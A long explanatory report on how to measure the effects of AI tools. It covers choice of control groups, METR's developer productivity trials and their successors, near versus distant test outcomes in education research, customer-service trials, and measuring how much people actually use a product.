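| What the control teams have | What the trial measures |
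|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | What AI adds to casework |
| Whatever they use now, including their own chatbots | What buying the assistant would add |
| An ordinary chatbot | What the assistant's special features add |
| The same assistant with an older model | What the upgrade adds |
| An experienced colleague to ask | How the assistant compares with human help |

Most people who ask whether AI works have in mind a comparison with no AI, but that comparison is increasingly artificial in offices where staff have used AI for years. The comparison in the second row suits most buying decisions, though its result goes out of date as staff habits change. An ordinary chatbot is a demanding comparison for a specialised product, and it's useful to the buyer because the product may be just a rebranded chatbot at a higher price.

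Education researchers have compared AI with several alternatives. Contractor and Reyes cite a college physics study that compared AI with a class built around active learning, and a study on a school maths platform that compared an AI tutor with pre-written hints and with human tutors. In a high school Python course, researchers compared an AI tutor that chose each student's next problem with the same tutor giving problems in a fixed order. Both groups had the tutor, so the trial could measure only what the choice of problems added.

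Ranking the effects from such studies in one list makes little sense, because their meaning depends on the comparison. An effect of zero for an AI tutor would be disappointing if the comparison were pre-written hints, but very good news for any school that can't afford human tutors if the comparison were a good human tutor and the interval were narrow enough to rule out a serious loss.

### METR's 2025 trial with software developers

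METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, faced a severe form of the control group problem in two trials with programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the first.

METR recruited 16 developers who worked regularly on large, well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI. The 246 jobs took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers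 $150 an hour.

Randomising jobs instead of people means that every developer works both with and without AI. Differences in skill then largely cancel out, so a trial with only 16 people can produce a usable result. Listing the jobs before randomising them also stops AI from changing what counts as a job. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces.

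The control condition banned generative AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025. The researchers defined the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and estimated it at +19 percent, with an interval from +2 to +39. Developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI.

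Before the work, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Economists who read the study design predicted a 39 percent cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. AI slowed the developers down, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, so a survey of them would have wrongly suggested that AI saved time. Their mistaken belief may also help explain the slowdown, since nobody had to use AI and a developer who could tell when it was wasting time could have stopped using it.

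The trial set an unusually tough comparison for AI: experts who had known the code for years. Similarly, the federal study often compared software with a trained teacher giving an ordinary lesson. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. The researchers considered 21 possible contributors to the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six, with the rest unclear. They also warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting. People discussing the result often left out this warning. The models in the trial are now very old.

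### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 jobs across 143 projects, and METR again randomized each job. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates and gives reasons not to trust them.

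| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but they also include savings large enough to matter to employers. People had begun to avoid the control condition at several stages, so the estimates may be unreliable. Taken at face value, those for the new developers suggest that AI made little difference by late 2025.

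Some developers wouldn't join METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they left some jobs off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided listing jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Others listed jobs but didn't finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one developer completed none of his no-AI jobs.

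Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5 percent on seven of them and by half on the other three, which saves 18.5 percent overall. If the developer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the coin tosses that decide which of the remaining jobs use AI are still fair, but the trial finds a saving of only 5 percent.

METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain. That conclusion assumes developers know which jobs AI would speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. The later data modestly support the assumption. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed them and found a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the jobs developers withheld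 from the trial resembled this second group, or were more extreme, the published figures are too low. The reanalysis can't show by how much, because it has no data on the withheld jobs.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away developers who would have accepted working without AI for more money. Some developers did something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a job by itself over many steps) was running, so they found it hard to say how long the agent's job had taken. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much.

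The education trials rarely had trouble finding people willing to go without the technology being tested. Teachers in the federal study's control group kept teaching lessons they already knew, and probably few of them felt deprived. A no-AI control group works well when the tool is new or not very useful. As people come to depend on the tool, the volunteers and tasks that remain in the trial are increasingly those for which it matters least, so the estimated effect can stay near zero while the real effect grows.

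METR points out in its later survey that the cost also grows. At $150 an hour, a trial would pay $300 for the job when it takes two hours with AI, and $3,000 when it takes 20 hours without.

### What METR has tried since

METR has tried several other methods instead of repeating the trial in its old form, and each uses a different substitute for the control group.

One method uses records of people working with AI. In a METR research note, Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. For seven people, Deng estimated that the jobs would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI (METR, 2026). The comparison is an estimate because nobody did the same jobs without AI. Deng treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, since people give AI the jobs that suit it, including some that they would otherwise have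 skipped.

Another method is to ask people to compare their work with what they would have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while the median estimates for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for work they wouldn't have thought worth doing by hand, such as a handsome dashboard that would have taken a week.

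There is good reason to discount these answers. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Their estimates may be more accurate, or they may have learned to expect small gains.

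METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) compared Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with its own past. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. His central estimate was lower, around 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

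Without a control group, the estimate includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2024. For example, AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per job when AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

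METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company, also compared Anthropic with its own past. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused the acceleration.

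The most promising new method brings back random assignment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight working hours to speed up the same program, a script for training a model further. METR randomly gave some of them the model Fable 5 and the others the earlier Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

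Everyone in the pilot could use AI, and because METR set the task, participants couldn't hold back a favourite job. However, the pilot covers only one task, which has a clear numerical score. It also measures only the gain from one model to the next, so it can't establish how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. They would be 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed on such a task, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all.

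### Keeping a fair comparison when people already use AI

An organisation with fewer resources than METR can still use several of these designs, and some that METR did not try.

Randomising tasks requires the fewest people, as the first METR trial showed. It suits work that comes in separate pieces of similar size, such as case files. The agency could have its computer system decide at random which files come with an AI summary, so that caseworkers can't choose. But what caseworkers learn from AI on one file may help them with later files that have no summary, which would raise the control results. If staff must give up a tool they rely on, the trial should be short and pay enough that few refuse, but a short trial shows little about how people work over a year.

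Comparing model versions avoids the refusals. Outside the laboratory, it usually requires an event that changes who has which model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used a US export control directive that, in June 2026, cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. She compared the change in results among 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with the change among 8,908 who had stayed with Opus 4.8. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the suspension.

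The share of proposed code changes that developers merged into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The comparison is good because a government order removed everyone's access to the model at once. But these developers' projects merged about 93 percent of their changes within a week even before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of changes, 95 percent had been merged by the developers who proposed them, so a better model could do little to raise the share. The developers had also had Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension and used it for only about a quarter of their changes when it returned, so this evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as the paper's title.

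In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the tool, but a lottery decides when. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this an underused opportunity, because companies often introduce products in phases and would only need to let researchers influence the order. If managers choose the order and start with the most enthusiastic teams, the comparison loses most of its value. Teams late in the order may also put off training or find their own chatbots while they wait.

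When everyone already has access, the agency can randomise encouragement. It might offer half the teams a training session and weekly reminders, and give the other half neither. Nobody loses access, so few people will object. The result applies only to people whom the encouragement persuaded, not to the enthusiasts who would have used the assistant anyway. If encouragement raises use from 60 to 70 percent, it changes the behaviour of only one person in ten, so the agency will need a very large trial to detect the effect. The training should cover the assistant and leave out general advice on casework.

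Whatever the design, researchers need to record how much AI the control group uses. Contractor and Reyes used proctors, ChatGPT logs and students' own reports, and found almost no use where AI was forbidden, compared with about 70 percent where it was allowed. This monitoring is feasible for an hour in a computer lab. For longer studies, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment or facing other penalties. They also noted that rewarding good performance makes a study more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

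Some interviewees would exclude people who broke the rules. This is as risky as dropping non-users from the treated group, because the rule-breakers may be the people who were struggling most or those best at using AI. It is safer to keep everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, report the control group's AI use alongside the effect, and present any analysis without the rule-breakers as a secondary result.

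## Choosing an outcome

If the agency gives its caseworkers an assistant that drafts letters, they will probably send more letters. It is much less certain that applicants will get correct decisions sooner, and even a perfectly randomised trial can't show whether they do if the researchers only count letters. Education researchers have had the same problem with tests, because pupils who use a product tend to do best on questions that resemble the product.

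### Tests that resemble the product

In Tes' *The EEF view*, the Education Endowment Foundation gives the example of a vocabulary programme. Researchers who test pupils on the words the programme taught will probably find a large effect, since the control group had no special reason to learn those words. This result confirms that pupils learned something from the lessons, but a school would also want to know whether they now read better.

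Slavin and Madden's *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* examined 17 studies that the What Works Clearinghouse had accepted by early 2008. In maths, the average effect was 0.45 SD on tests of material that only the treated pupils had studied, and −0.03 SD on tests of material that both groups had studied. In reading, the averages were 0.51 and 0.06. The gap was about as wide within the ten studies that used both kinds of test. At the time, the clearinghouse averaged results from both kinds, so a program could earn the clearinghouse's top rating mainly from tests of things the control group had never been taught.

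One of those programs was Daisy Quest, which teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. In one study, some children used Daisy Quest, some learned the same skills from a teacher, and others used unrelated maths and drawing software. On the same tests, the Daisy Quest children scored 0.85 SD higher than the children with unrelated software and 0.46 SD lower than the children with a teacher. A test can therefore be fair for comparing two ways of teaching the same skills, but strongly favour a program when the comparison group wasn't taught those skills.

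The same pattern appears in larger reviews. Cheung and Slavin (2016) compared 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large on experimenters' own tests as on independent tests, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). That alone doesn't prove that the tests caused the difference, since researchers who write their own tests may also run smaller studies or study better programmes.

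Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) checked some of these possibilities. They used 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral, and sorted the tests by whether the people who made them had a stake in the programme. Within the same study, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 SD larger on tests made by people with a stake. Comparing tests within a study holds the programme and the trial's design constant, so better programmes can't explain the gap. This gap is at least four times the average effect of 0.06 SD in large school trials, so the choice of test can easily matter more than the choice of programme.

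### Why the gap exists

Wolf and Harbatkin found no sign that better implementation or weaker studies caused the gap. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things.

In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) looked for the cause of these differences in pupils' answers to individual questions. If a programme improves a skill in general, pupils should gain by similar amounts on every question that uses the skill, whereas if it mostly prepares them for particular questions, they should gain a lot on those and little on the rest.

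Across 54 effects from 32 randomised trials, gains were more uneven on the researchers' own tests. In one vocabulary test, the treated pupils' advantage averaged about 0.5 SD but was more than 3 SD on the word "settle", which the programme reportedly hadn't taught directly. Effects averaged 0.10 SD on independent tests and were 0.14 SD larger on researchers' tests. Unevenness explained little of this gap, which only fell to 0.12 SD after accounting for it. In an earlier version of the paper, with 45 effects, the same gap fell from 0.24 to 0.15 SD, so unevenness now looks like a weaker explanation.

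This result does not rule out the possibility that researchers test what they taught. If every question on a test matches the programme equally well, pupils will make large, similar gains on every question, and an analysis that looks for uneven gains won't detect the match. Most of the 32 trials also supplied only one kind of test, so part of the 0.14 may come from differences between programmes.

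### What a broad test can miss

Tests that aren't independent can also count, because a broad test can hide a real gain if few of its questions cover what the product teaches. In an invented example, a fractions program helps the average pupil answer one more question correctly on a 50-question maths test.

| Questions | Control average | Treated average | SD | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
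| 5 on fractions | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 45 on other topics | 25.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 0.00 |
| Whole test | 27.5 | 28.5 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

The effect sizes of 0.67 and 0.10 describe the same extra correct answer. A developer would quote 0.67, and a head teacher whose pupils are stuck on fractions has good reason to care about that figure. A sceptic would quote 0.10, which many trials would be too small to distinguish from zero.

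The broad test also has the advantage of counting what pupils lost. If the program took time from geometry and the average pupil got one fewer geometry question right, the effect would be zero on the whole test but still 0.67 on the fractions test.

Researchers can give both a near test, which covers what the product teaches, and a distant test, which covers the wider result the buyer wants. Slavin and Madden suggest this for a hypothetical biology course built around historical experiments. Researchers should report both effects with their confidence intervals, and state which one they chose as the main outcome before seeing any data. They should also state whether the control group studied the material on the near test, and print some of the questions.

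The two effects shouldn't be averaged. Slavin and Madden imagine a trial in which Latin lessons raise Latin scores by 2.0 SD but don't change English vocabulary scores. The average effect, 1.0 SD, would be wrong for both subjects.

Leaders of the What Works Clearinghouse defended mixing near tests with others, arguing that tests differ by degree and nobody can draw a clear line. Slavin and Madden's answer is to ask first what the control group learned. A standardised algebra test is a near test if only the treated pupils have had algebra lessons, even though it looks independent. This rule won't settle every case, but most of the tests behind Daisy Quest's rating would have counted as near under it.

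### Results with the tool and results without it

With older software, pupils normally took the final test without the program. AI can do the test for them, so researchers have to decide whether to allow AI when they measure performance.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that could give them answers, others used a version that offered hints but held back the answers, and the rest had no AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results.

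| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Score on the unaided test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No different |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot learned less than they would have done without AI, and pupils with the hints version seem to have learned about the same. A school with only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, and that holding back the answers largely prevented the harm. But the hints version more than doubled the number of problems solved in practice and produced no visible gain on the test, so practice scores were a poor guide to learning even with the safer product.

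AI doesn't always reduce what people can do alone. In Contractor and Reyes's computer-lab experiment, the gain was 0.28 SD on an immediate unaided test and 0.21 SD a week later. The later result has a p-value of .068, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.44. Some of the gain probably lasted, but the experiment can't rule out that none did. The drop between the two tests could also easily be due to chance.

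The students also wrote an essay in each session. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but a detector flagged much more of that group's text as AI-generated. The higher marks could reflect learning or ChatGPT's prose. The AI group's second essays, written a week later without AI, were 0.24 SD better, with an interval that just includes zero. The essay result is less secure than the test result because Contractor and Reyes had reported in July 2026 that essay quality changed little.

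What students did with AI seems to have mattered. The researchers read the ChatGPT logs and found that 61 percent of AI users had asked it to explain things or otherwise worked with it, while 9 percent had it do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote first essays that were 1.50 SD better than the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were 0.14 SD worse, and their test scores had gone from 0.29 SD above the control group to 0.24 SD below. But this group was only about half a dozen students, and they chose to work that way. Six other experiments cited by Contractor and Reyes provide better evidence, because they randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool more as a tutor. Later test scores rose in four of them.

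Researchers also need to ensure that students take an unaided test without help. The share of students who admitted breaking the rules on the first test, for example by looking things up, was 9.6 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that violations account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, which is one reason to trust the smaller, later figure more.

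Students in that experiment could win money for correct answers, whereas pupils at home can have AI do their homework. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county, using up to 30 months of school records. By June 2025, about 80 percent had started using AI. The researchers estimate that about six months after pupils started, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would have been without AI, and each assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower.

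The fall in exam scores is equivalent to 1.4 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The figure is this large partly because it is based on averages across seven to nine subjects, which vary less than scores in one subject. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the loss would be about half as large. Even 0.7 SD is far larger than any effect, positive or negative, in the large trials of older software.

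The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Like Hua, they used difference-in-differences, here comparing pupils who started using AI with pupils who never did. The two groups' scores had moved together before the first group started, and only five pupils without AI ever had a fall as large as 20 percent. But pupils reported their own starting dates, sometimes years later, and a pupil who is losing interest in school may well start copying homework from AI at the same time.

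The estimated effect also depends on the exam. Teachers write and mark the monthly exams, which often resemble recent homework, while outside experts write and mark the broader entrance exams for high school and college. In June 2025 the average estimated loss was 7 percent on each entrance exam, compared with 14 and 11 percent on the regular exams that the same year groups took that month. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the entrance exams covering years of material, much of which pupils had learned before they had AI. A test that closely matches recent schoolwork can evidently show larger harms, as well as larger benefits, than a broader test.

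Most of the loss was among the roughly four in five AI users who finished their homework faster than even the quickest pupils without AI. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got similar exam marks. These pupils may have been more conscientious to begin with, though their earlier marks were no better. Either way, a school that judged AI by homework marks would have seen a benefit instead of a loss.

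Workplace studies that take the tool away and then measure performance have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers' work. In another, developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI did substantially worse on a test taken without AI.

### When results with the tool are the right outcome

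If staff will always have the tool and the employer is buying finished work, the trial should measure the quality and speed of work done with the tool, rather than how well staff perform without it. Few employers, for example, care how well an accountant adds up without a spreadsheet.

That argument is weaker in some jobs. A caseworker who checks an AI summary against the file needs to be able to spot a missing fact unaided. Trainees need to learn the work before anyone can rely on them to check it. And a supplier can withdraw a tool with little notice, as happened to the developers who lost Fable 5 for 19 days. In these cases the employer should measure performance with and without the tool, and weigh any loss of unaided skill against the gains.

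Even when assisted work is clearly the right thing to measure, there is still a choice between outcomes. Alibaba's customer service trial covered 5,940 agents and lasted four weeks in early 2024. Ni and colleagues found that offering agents the AI assistant had these effects:

| Outcome | Average in the data | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter |
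| Length of the chat | 7 minutes 46 seconds | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 0.04 higher |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | 38% | No detectable change |

The 7.9 percent speedup is only about three seconds, and the saving over the whole chat is about five seconds. Ratings rose more among agents who actually used the assistant, by an estimated 0.18 points. Customers seem to have found the service slightly better, but just as many had to come back.

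Ni and colleagues think that better service has value even if it solves no more problems, which is reasonable for a company that competes on customer experience. A company that bought the assistant to reduce repeat contacts would have been disappointed. Repeat contacts may also have been too distant an outcome for this product, because agents sometimes needed a seller's agreement or approval from another system to carry out a solution, and faster typing can't speed that up.

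Customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, but response rates were similar in both groups, which suggests that the assistant did not change who left a rating. Results were worse than average for the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the trial. Their ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents were also slower to return to a customer when they used AI while handling several chats at once, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked well.

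The apparent effect of AI on customer service depends on which outcome a study measures. Ni and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of technical support by Brynjolfsson and others, in which AI helped agents resolve more problems per hour but hardly changed customer satisfaction.

### Why users' own estimates aren't enough

Asking people how much a tool helps them is quick and inexpensive, but their answers are often wrong because they have to imagine how the same work would have gone without it. The developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

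Contractor and Reyes asked students in both groups how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. Students who had worked without AI expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain of 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0, very close to the measured gain. So people with recent experience of a tool can estimate its effect accurately on average, at least just after a test.

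But the same students answered a similar question inaccurately. After the first learning session, the AI group rated their knowledge of the topic no higher than the control group rated theirs, yet they later scored 7.2 points higher on the test. In Turkey, pupils who had used AI made the opposite error and overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained, whereas surveys of students had suggested that little had changed.

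Users sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how much a tool helps them, so researchers can't correct a survey by subtracting a fixed amount. They need a measured result to tell which way the survey is wrong. Surveys are still the right way to find out whether people enjoy using a tool, which matters to employers who want to keep their staff.

### Outcomes for the agency's trial

The agency should start with a result it would want even if the assistant didn't exist, such as correct decisions. The number of summaries produced and how well they read are near measures. They are worth recording, because summaries full of mistakes would help explain why a trial found no effect on decisions. But the agency shouldn't use these measures to decide whether to buy the assistant.

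The outcome should combine speed with accuracy. If caseworkers with the assistant close 12 cases a week and get 88 percent right, they make 10.6 correct decisions. If caseworkers without it close 11 and get 97 percent right, they make 10.7. The first group closes 9 percent more cases, but it makes slightly fewer correct decisions and more than four times as many wrong ones. The agency should also publish the number of wrong decisions, because approving one applicant quickly doesn't help another who was wrongly refused.

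Experienced assessors could measure accuracy by deciding a random sample of cases again, without knowing which caseworkers had the assistant. They should see the original file but not the AI summary, because they may repeat the summary's omissions. The sample has to come from all closed cases, because a sample of only those where the applicant complained would leave out people who accepted a wrong decision.

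| Outcome | How to measure it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions per caseworker per week (main outcome) | Closed cases, multiplied by the share that assessors judge correct | Assessors may disagree with each other |
| Time from application to decision | Dates in the case system | Staff may leave difficult cases until after the trial |
| Repeat contacts about the same case | Phone and email records | Some people give up instead of calling again |
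| Decisions without AI | A supervised exercise on standard files, for a random sample from both groups | Staff may not try hard on an exercise |
| Staff satisfaction | An anonymous survey | Managers may read it as evidence of time saved |

The agency should choose the main outcome before the trial starts, because one of the five may look good by luck. The exercise without AI matters most for new caseworkers, who may never have learned to do the job without it. Both groups should take the exercise under the same conditions, with files that none of the caseworkers have seen.

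The agency can first test its accuracy measure on last year's cases. If assessors agree with 98 percent of the old decisions, the assistant has almost no room to improve accuracy, and the trial should mainly measure whether it saves time without making decisions worse. If assessors often disagree with each other about the same file, the agency needs clearer marking rules before it runs a trial.

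## Measuring whether people use the product

Suppose the agency's trial ends with the assistant teams making no more correct decisions than the control teams. If caseworkers used the assistant on most of their files, the result is evidence that it doesn't help them make more correct decisions. If the typical caseworker opened it twice in six months, the agency has learned what buying the assistant achieved but very little about what the assistant can do. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they recorded use during the trial.

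Dosage is how much a person used the product, in minutes, sessions or tasks. Implementation fidelity is how closely they used it as its designers intended. A caseworker who pastes the assistant's summary into every decision without opening the file has high dosage but poor fidelity if the designers meant the summary as a guide to the file. In the federal software study, the shortfall was mainly in dosage, since sixth-graders used the products for far less time than the vendors recommended.

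### The 5 percent problem

In 2022 three researchers at Khan Academy, a non-profit whose free website offers maths videos and exercises, published a study of pupils in 99 American school districts. They reported an effect of 0.26 SD for pupils who used the site for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week. Laurence Holt pointed out in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024) that only 4.7 percent of the pupils had used it that much.

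Holt found the same wording in studies of other maths programs, which reported effects of 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL among pupils who used the program as recommended or designed. He says that a similarly low share of pupils used these products that way, and that reports usually give the share in a footnote, if at all. He compares this to a drug that 95 out of 100 patients don't take as prescribed.

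Even if Khan Academy caused the whole 0.26 SD, a district's average would rise by only about 0.012 SD (0.047 × 0.26) if 4.7 percent of its pupils gained that much and the rest gained nothing. Hardly any school trial is large enough to detect an effect that small. So a large effect in the developer's study and a near-zero effect in an independent trial could both be correct.

It is less clear why so few pupils use these programs as recommended. Some may be less motivated, but a Harvard study of DreamBox that Holt cites found that teachers' and schools' practices mattered more than pupils' preferences. The software can also discourage pupils. Stacy Marple, a researcher who has watched several such programs in classrooms, saw a seventh-grader click each possible answer in turn because the girl didn't understand an instruction to "isolate the variable". In another class, few pupils watched the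 help videos, because the program counted a video as a hint and took points off.

### Heavy users and light users

The 0.26 may be too large even for the 4.7 percent, because nobody assigned pupils to practise more or less. Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, explain that the figure comes from comparing pupils who practised at least 30 minutes a week with apparently similar pupils who had access but practised less than 15.

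A maths program that teaches nothing can appear to work if keen pupils use it more. In an invented example, keen pupils improve by 12 points in a year and other pupils by 7, whether or not they have the program. If 80 percent of heavy users and 40 percent of light users are keen, heavy users gain 11 points on average and light users gain 9. On a test with a standard deviation of 20, that 2-point difference looks like an effect of 0.10 SD. Matching pupils on last year's scores wouldn't help, because keen pupils start at the same level as the others but improve faster.

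*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of an AI tutor that has this weakness. In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, got access to Goblins, a maths practice website whose AI tutor helps with each step by text, by speech and on a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used the site less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equated this to about three extra months of learning.

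Barshay warns that motivation might explain the difference, but the comparison could also understate the effect. Teachers decided who used the site. They were advised to use it with struggling pupils, and some did, while others assigned it to whole classes or ignored it. If the heavy users had difficulties that their earlier scores didn't capture, the true effect is larger than 0.11. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial, which is the right response.

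The figures on use are more reliable than the figure on learning, but they depend a lot on the threshold. Half of the pupils did at least two problems a week, which would be impressive for education software. Only 6 percent used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, the amount other products often recommend, and by that standard it has the same problem as Khan Academy. A company that can choose its threshold after seeing the results can pick one that makes its product look good, so researchers should set the threshold beforehand.

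### What a few hours of practice can do

Holt wrote that the other 95 percent of pupils see minimal gains, if any. Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* reports more hopeful results from a later study of about 200,000 American pupils who had access to Khan Academy between 2021 and 2023. They used it for about six hours a year on average. Scores rose roughly in a straight line with use. The researchers found no minimum below which practice seemed to do nothing, though one of them, Emma Brunskill, had expected one.

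*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) estimates an average gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice in a year, and 0.0086 SD in the classes where students mastered the most skills per hour of practice. At the average rate, six hours of practice adds about 0.03 SD. Light users therefore probably benefit a little, but Holt is right that the gain is too small to show up in a district's results.

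The same rate casts doubt on the 0.26. At 0.0047 SD an hour, a pupil would need about 55 extra hours in a year to get that far ahead, or about an hour and a half a week over 36 school weeks. The Stanford data cover only about zero to 30 hours, so the rate may not hold for the heaviest users. Still, much of the 0.26 probably reflects existing differences between pupils who practise a lot and those who don't. The Goblins figure looks high for the same reason. If a problem takes ten minutes, 50 problems take a little over eight hours, worth 0.04 SD at the average Khan Academy rate. Either the AI tutor is considerably better than ordinary practice software or its users were different to begin with.

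The Stanford study wasn't randomised either. It used differences between classrooms in how much pupils practised, and records that followed pupils over several years. This accounts for differences in pupils' motivation better than simply comparing heavy and light users, but it can't rule out that teachers who make time for practice also teach better in other ways. Two of the researchers work at Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board, according to Stanford University.

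Progress through the material mattered more than time. When the researchers measured skills mastered instead of hours, the benefits to pupils who started behind and pupils who started ahead were closer to equal. Brunskill advises teachers to watch progress rather than time spent. Most products log minutes, though, and a pupil can sit idle in front of an open program for half an hour.

### Coaching teachers to use Khan Academy

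To find out whether more practice causes more learning, researchers have to change how much people practise. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to do this by giving each teacher a coach. The two met at the start and then weekly to set goals, solve problems with the software, set up assignments and identify pupils who were falling behind. Across the study, the offer of the programme raised maths scores by 0.12 to 0.22 standard deviations.

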